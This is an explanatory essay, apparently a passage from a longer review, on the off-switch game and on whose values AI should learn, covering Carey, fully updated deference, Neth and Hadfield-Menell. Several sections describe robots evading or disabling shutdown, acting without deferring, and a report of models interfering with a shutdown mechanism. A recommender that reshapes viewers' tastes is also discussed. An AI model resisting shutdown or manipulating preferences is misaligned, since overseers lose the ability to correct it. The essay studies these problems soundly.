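A robot with this error thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is uncertain which, but both are better than 1, so it will take the action whatever the person says. In 5% of games, the person loses 50 as a result, which lowers their average by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2 in a game, the person loses on average whatever they do. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it.

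Carey then supposed that the programmers had hard-coded the robot to shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where it would receive the shutdown order, the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes a working robot shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot expected to earn by carrying on leaves it indifferent to being shut down, so it will avoid the switch for even a tiny benefit.

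He also found a gap in the test for missing features. A robot that can't tell two actions apart may predict every order correctly and still carry out the wrong action. If one of those actions is shutting down, the robot could pass the test and then ignore the off switch forever.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey objected that people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong, possibly those beliefs. He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if much of the rest of the program was faulty. Some later proposals also treat shutdown separately from the robot's ordinary task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds a penalty for first moves that permanently remove future options, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences,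 and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related objection that it calls the problem of fully updated deference. A robot might be able to learn what people want without leaving the decision to them. In the running example, it could disable its switch, watch the person to find out whether the action was good, and then decide for itself. If it could find out for certain, this plan would be worth 8, while asking would be worth 8 − 12e. If the person ever makes mistakes, the robot would therefore rather learn first and decide alone.

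Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out this limit themselves. It arises because the robot in their game learns only from the person's use of the switch. For this reason, *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture".

If the robot reaches the right conclusion, the person still gets what they want. The danger is that it reaches the wrong one and no longer has any reason to listen. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Once it has learned the colour, it considers people's objections to the paperclips irrelevant.

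Russell replied that such an AI must have started out giving zero probability to everything people really want, and that designers should give it a broader prior. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is an action, so if observing might do harm, for instance because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot has a reason to ask about that too. If the AI's final idea of what people want were only 0.1% off, people might still be much better off with its help than without it.

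Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to be certain to stop learning. It will stop once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, and it can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He expected that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values.

The disagreement is about whether the AI could end up wrong in a way that no further evidence would correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives Yudkowsky some support, because a false assumption about how people make mistakes can persist no matter how much the AI observes. The theorem doesn't show how bad the result would be, and Russell gives no calculation for his 0.1%, nor does Yudkowsky for his prediction of disaster.

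The original papers contain advice that bears on both objections. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advised designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. This would prevent the failures Carey and Yudkowsky described, but it requires designers to allow for everything that might matter, including their own bugs. Milli and colleagues' advice to err towards obedience is easier to follow, because designers don't have to know what they've left out. But it is only useful if the robot is programmed to obey even when it calculates that it shouldn't, which is close to what Carey asked for.

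### What the person can't see

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. In 2025, Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In one example, an assistant has written some code to delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system they have, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

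| Person's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, which earns 1 on average. The pair does better, earning 1.75, if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. So the assistant should sometimes run code without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

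Garber and colleagues found cases where an assistant defers less to a better-informed person. In a variant with three system versions, if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. If the person can see the whole number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking. The person can then infer from a question that the code is the other type, and they know enough to use that information.

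Letting the assistant send a short message can also make it defer less. But if it can tell the person everything it has seen, always deferring is again among the best plans. The result is therefore less worrying for an AI doing simple tasks than for one that knows far more than it could ever explain.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the robot learn from the person's stated preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes they like better. They confirmed that if the person makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty alone isn't enough. They ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot saw 30 noisy preferences and then decided what to do. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they used rough approximations.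 If asking has any drawback, however small, a robot with no uncertainty won't ask even a rational person.

Benavoli and colleagues also considered people who can't rank their options, either because two recipes seem equally good or because they care about several things that conflict. Deferring may then have several possible values instead of one. Whether the robot should defer can depend on whether it compares the worst or the best of these values with what it could get by deciding alone. The mathematics doesn't determine which comparison to use, so designers would have to choose.

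The philosopher Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questioned the assumptions about the robot. The theorem assumes that the robot maximizes expected value, is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and has perfect access to the person's preferences. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, so a real robot would have to approximate it. If the robot knows that it might update wrongly, turning down free information can be rational.

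Robots that pay special attention to bad outcomes may also avoid information, because it might mislead them. The worst-case planning in *Inverse Reward Design* causes a similar problem here. In the running example, asking someone who is wrong 10% of the time is worth −2 if the action is bad. Switching off is worth 0, so a robot that planned for the worst case would switch itself off without asking.

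Neth also gave an example in which a robot called Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel. Booking it is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, Rob books without asking. This is the same effect as in the earlier example with e, but Neth also distinguished between learning from someone and deferring to them. If the robot that was 98% sure its action was good asked someone who is wrong 10% of the time, and they said no, it would still be 84% sure. It would have learned from the answer but, given the choice, would go ahead anyway.

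Neth accepted that a robot might defer in most cases, but argued that this isn't enough if a single failure could be catastrophic. He saw no reason to think failures would be extremely rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want. Current AI agents aren't built to play this game. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), some leading models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

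## Whose values should the machine learn?

The models discussed so far involve one robot and one person, who wants something definite. In the second half of the Future of Life Institute interview, Perry asked what happens when a machine affects billions of people who disagree. Hadfield-Menell was much less sure of his answers, and said he still didn't fully understand what it means for one machine to be aligned with one person.

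### A chess adviser that is usually wrong

Hadfield-Menell described to Perry a program that gives chess advice, 90% of it bad, and asked whether the program was value-aligned. Perry said no. Hadfield-Menell then explained that the program searches for a win, which is the right goal, and always finds one if it is within ten steps, but can't look far enough ahead to be useful the rest of the time. When he described the search first, people almost always called the same program aligned but stupid.

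He then asked about the program's heuristic, the rule of thumb it uses to rank positions when it can't find a win. He probably wouldn't call the program aligned if an enemy had chosen the heuristic to make you lose. He wasn't sure about a program whose heuristic just happened to be bad, though the two programs could give exactly the same advice.

When Perry interviewed him again for the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell added another version, in which all the program's moves are worked out in advance and stored in a table. The advice would be the same, but there would be no search and no goal to inspect. Perry suggested measuring alignment by the program's chance of achieving your goal. Hadfield-Menell replied that this only measures how well the program plays, and that by this measure nothing could be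 aligned with a person whose goal was impossible.

"Aligned" can therefore mean having the right goal or giving good results, and a machine with limited abilities can do either without the other. You can't tell from its moves alone whether it has the wrong goal or pursues the right one badly, just as Armstrong and Mindermann couldn't separate a person's goals from their mistakes. The difference matters because more computing power would help a program with the right goal but make one with the wrong goal more dangerous. Hadfield-Menell expected alignment to remain partly a case of "I know it when I see it".

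### Learning a community's norms

Perry imagined collecting data about a culture and training a system on its values. Hadfield-Menell wanted a system that keeps working out which communities it is in and what each of them accepts. People behave differently at work, at home and around children, and anyone who can't adjust gets shunned. He thought humans evolved this ability because they had to cooperate, and that parents still pass on norms to their children. AI systems haven't faced the same pressure, so designers would have to reproduce some of that process. He could imagine giving a system a guardian, whose values it would learn and extend as a child does.

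The same month, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared reward functions to contracts. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, had studied how contracts work despite leaving things out. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not mention what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward functions have similar gaps, and the paper argues that even designers who do their job well should expect them.

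In its main example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward includes no penalty for breaking it. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply the terms that the contract leaves out. She knows that her employer could fire her or charge her for the damage, and she would feel guilty.

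Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted robots to predict when a community would condemn an action and to count that risk against the action. Suppose the direct path gains the robot 2 points and condemnation loses it 10. If the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that people would condemn it for breaking the vase, the direct path is worth 2 − 9 = −7, so it goes around. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, the chance might be only 5%, and the direct path is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the robot takes it. A fixed rule about vases would get one of these cases wrong. They therefore thought a robot needed the ability to read a community's norms, whatever they are, rather than a list of them.

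They described learning norms as a separate research programme from learning preferences. Norms emerge from the way people in a group respond to one another, so you can't work them out by studying each person's wishes on their own. A person's preferences may even result from norms. For example, she may prefer to walk around the vase because she expects others to object if she doesn't.

*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls this an argument by analogy. The analogy explains well why rewards have gaps, but it is less helpful for filling them. The worker already cares about her job and her reputation. A robot doesn't, so somebody has to set the penalty for condemnation at 10 points, because with a penalty of 1 the robot would go through the vase.

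### Matching human morality

Hadfield-Menell thought designers should concentrate on "mundane" ethics, the things almost everyone agrees are wrong, because it gives them a clearer target. He thought the designer of a self-driving car should ask which responses are acceptable, how the car will learn what the people involved want, and what to do when the two conflict. He preferred these questions to the trolley problem, which people often apply to self-driving cars and which asks whom the car should kill.

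He also wanted designers to build in as little of their own morality as possible. He didn't want a few people in a room to choose everyone's values. He feared that a designer who tried to make a system surpass human morality would just be programming in their own beliefs. Even matching human morality seemed very hard to him.

Hadfield-Menell gave an example where a designer can't stay neutral. A robot is going to live with an uncontacted tribe and should probably respect its customs. If those customs include sexual abuse of children, does the robot have to take part? He didn't say which customs it should refuse to follow, but making it refuse any of them means building in some of the designer's morality.

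Perry pointed out that people once accepted slavery and now accept factory farming. A powerful system that matched today's morality might make today's wrongs permanent. Hadfield-Menell took this seriously but thought the danger was smaller if the system kept learning from many communities. He also distinguished between different values and different information. People who oppose factory farming may have the same values as everyone else but know more about it. A system with ordinary human values and far more information might therefore make better moral judgements than people do.

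This is a good reply when people disagree about facts, but it doesn't help with someone who knows exactly what happens on a factory farm and still doesn't care. Continuous learning has a similar limit, because a system can learn only from those who take part in setting the norms. That excludes farm animals today, and it would have mostly excluded enslaved people in a slaveholding society.

Hadfield-Menell asked Perry to choose between a system that opposes factory farming but would accept killing all humans, and one that is neutral about factory farming but wouldn't accept killing all humans. The second is safer for humans, but Perry could reasonably want a system that opposes both.

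Recent work gives some reasons to doubt that following existing norms is enough. In a passage from his 2026 book chapter, included in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer describes humans who are aligned with ants. These humans spear an anteater without hesitation, but when the ants start dying for no obvious reason, the humans carry on with their tasks, not knowing whether to respond. Conitzer also doubts that a far more capable AI could get useful guidance by asking us. It might be like asking a dog that has never been abroad whether you should move to Japan or Turkey.

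*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield but starts from contractualism, the view that morality rests on rules people could agree to. This view leaves more room to criticize current practice, since people may follow a rule that some of them would never have agreed to. It still doesn't settle who must agree, and animals can't agree to rules.

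### Combining everyone's preferences

Perry also asked about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Hadfield-Menell found it interesting but was wary of any fixed method for combining preferences, because whoever chooses the method indirectly imposes their own morals.

The method used to combine people's preferences can easily change the result. Say two people prefer a park to a car park by 1 point each, and a third prefers the car park by 3. The park wins a vote, but if you add up the points, the car park wins by 1. Under the noisy-rationality model, choices alone also can't separate how much someone cares from how reliably they choose, because the model's predictions depend only on β × value. The third person would make the same choices if they preferred the car park by only 1.5 but were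 twice as reliable, and then the park would win by either method.

Perry argued that someone has to make the metaethical decision about what makes a moral judgement right, or "we'll just forever be lost". Hadfield-Menell asked whether any single agent had to, since societies had developed their ways of combining preferences through argument and coordination. If forced to choose, he would devote equal effort to each individual and let them decide, as a "parliament", how to combine their values. Artificial agents might argue on people's behalf, as in a court.

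This would limit the designer's influence and let people revise the method later. But equal effort for each individual is already a moral principle. Somebody has to decide whether animals or future people count, and the parliament needs a rule for making its first decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accepted a version of Perry's point. Citing the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, they wrote that any coherent measure of social welfare needs collective judgements about which values to pursue, so some people's values will inevitably lose out. Hadfield-Menell disagrees with Perry about who makes those judgements.

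### Systems that change what people want

A system can also change what people want through what it shows them. Hadfield-Menell gave the example of YouTube's recommender, which did not explicitly model its effect on viewers' future desires.

Suppose a viewer would rate a documentary 5 and an angry political video 3. After a recommender shows them angry videos for a month, they would rate the documentary 2 and an angry video 8. By their original ratings, the recommender has made their viewing worse, but by their new ones it has made it much better. A system that maximizes ratings over a whole year can therefore score higher by changing the viewer's taste. IRL can estimate both sets of ratings, but it can't determine which set should count.

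Hadfield-Menell said he was "quite frankly not sure how to handle" this. He hoped that a system that learned human norms would also learn which kinds of manipulation people consider acceptable. That might rule out obvious abuses, but the system's influence can also change people's norms about persuasion.

In the 2019 Future of Life Institute episode, Perry gave the example of someone who becomes addicted to drugs. Hadfield-Menell said that you could describe this as a change in the person's values or in their beliefs, and that it is very hard to distinguish addiction from finding something you really like. A friend who calls the addiction bad is bringing in their own normative assumptions. He also said that preferences are in some sense a fiction, though a useful one, and that the fixed θ in CIRL is closer to what philosophers call welfare. This makes it more reasonable to treat θ as constant,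 but less plausible that the person knows θ from the start.

In his 2021 AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell discussed how much effort people put into their choices. A click deserves more thought if it determines which articles you see later than if it only opens one article, but people usually click without thinking. He noted that Facebook could measure how much people used the site, but not how much they regretted using it. The same concern applies to chatbots. MIT News reports that he told CNN developers train them to give "responses that people judge to be good".

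### People who don't know what they want yet

Hadfield-Menell told Perry that he had been thinking about people who discover their preferences through experience. Someone from a society without tea or coffee might ask for tea on the first day, but this doesn't mean they prefer it to coffee. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help such a person.

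A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, or "arms", with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In each round of the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. Only the person sees the reward, so the robot has to learn about the rewards from what the person asks for next.

If the person already knows what they like and makes only random mistakes, the robot can pull the arm they have asked for most often and lose only a finite amount of reward, however long the game lasts. But this can fail badly with someone who is still learning. If their first coffee is terrible, they may keep asking for tea, and a robot that keeps serving it never gives them a reason to reconsider.

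Chan and colleagues proved that the robot can avoid this if the person most often asks for the arm with the best average so far. The robot should make the person try every arm from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise pull the arm the person has requested most often. The average loss per round then falls towards zero.

They also found that the best learners aren't always the easiest to help. A person playing alone who repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss will keep going back to bad arms forever. But if each reward is either 0 or 1, the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each of this person's requests. It can then do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly.

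The experiments used simulated people, four arms and 50 rounds. For each type of learner, the researchers trained a neural network to choose the robot's moves. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward, depending on what it assumed about the person:

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes they know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best arm so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
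| Repeats wins and switches after losses | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks arms by their chance of being best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Follows a noisy model of human learning | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plays almost optimally (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right model, the robot helped every learner except the one who was already almost optimal. When it assumed the learners knew what they liked, it left four of the five worse off than they would have been alone. The wrong model of *learning* could also do harm. The first learner in the table benefited only when the robot's model was exactly right.

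In another version, the robot had to choose each round between pulling an arm itself and letting the person choose. It developed the three-stage strategy that Hadfield-Menell had described to Perry. It first tried different arms so that the person could learn about them, then watched which arms the person chose, and finally pulled the one the person seemed to like best. A robot that assumed the person already knew about the arms skipped the first stage.

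This makes a convincing case for modelling people as learners, at least in a world this simple. But the study had no human participants, and nobody knows which strategy in the table, if any, real people would follow. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extended the model to people who avoid risk. In Chan and colleagues' model, the person's tastes are fixed from the start, so making them try something can only teach them what they already like. If trying things could also change their tastes, the helpful first stage would raise the same problem as YouTube's recommender.

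### From one person to a society

In 2021 Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that working out what you want takes time and can be psychologically taxing, so even an ideal assistant shouldn't try to learn everything about a person's preferences. It might also have to convince them that a question is worth thinking about before their answer would be useful. He was most excited about extending CIRL to include this choice of how hard to think.

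He had also become more worried about aligning AI with individuals. In 2018 he had suggested that a system could adopt the values of a guardian. Three years later, he said it might be "fundamentally immoral" to give one person too much influence over the world's future. He added that better alignment could make things worse if Facebook learned to align its systems with its own goals but nobody could align Facebook with the public's goals. He suggested that we might want methods that can align a system only with a group, and that preferences might reside in societies instead of individuals.

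As of 2026, Hadfield-Menell's MIT page describes alignment as making AI follow the goals and values of its users "and of society as a whole". His group now works on the "multi-agent and societal structures" needed to oversee AI. It also studies learning from human feedback and what happens inside AI models.
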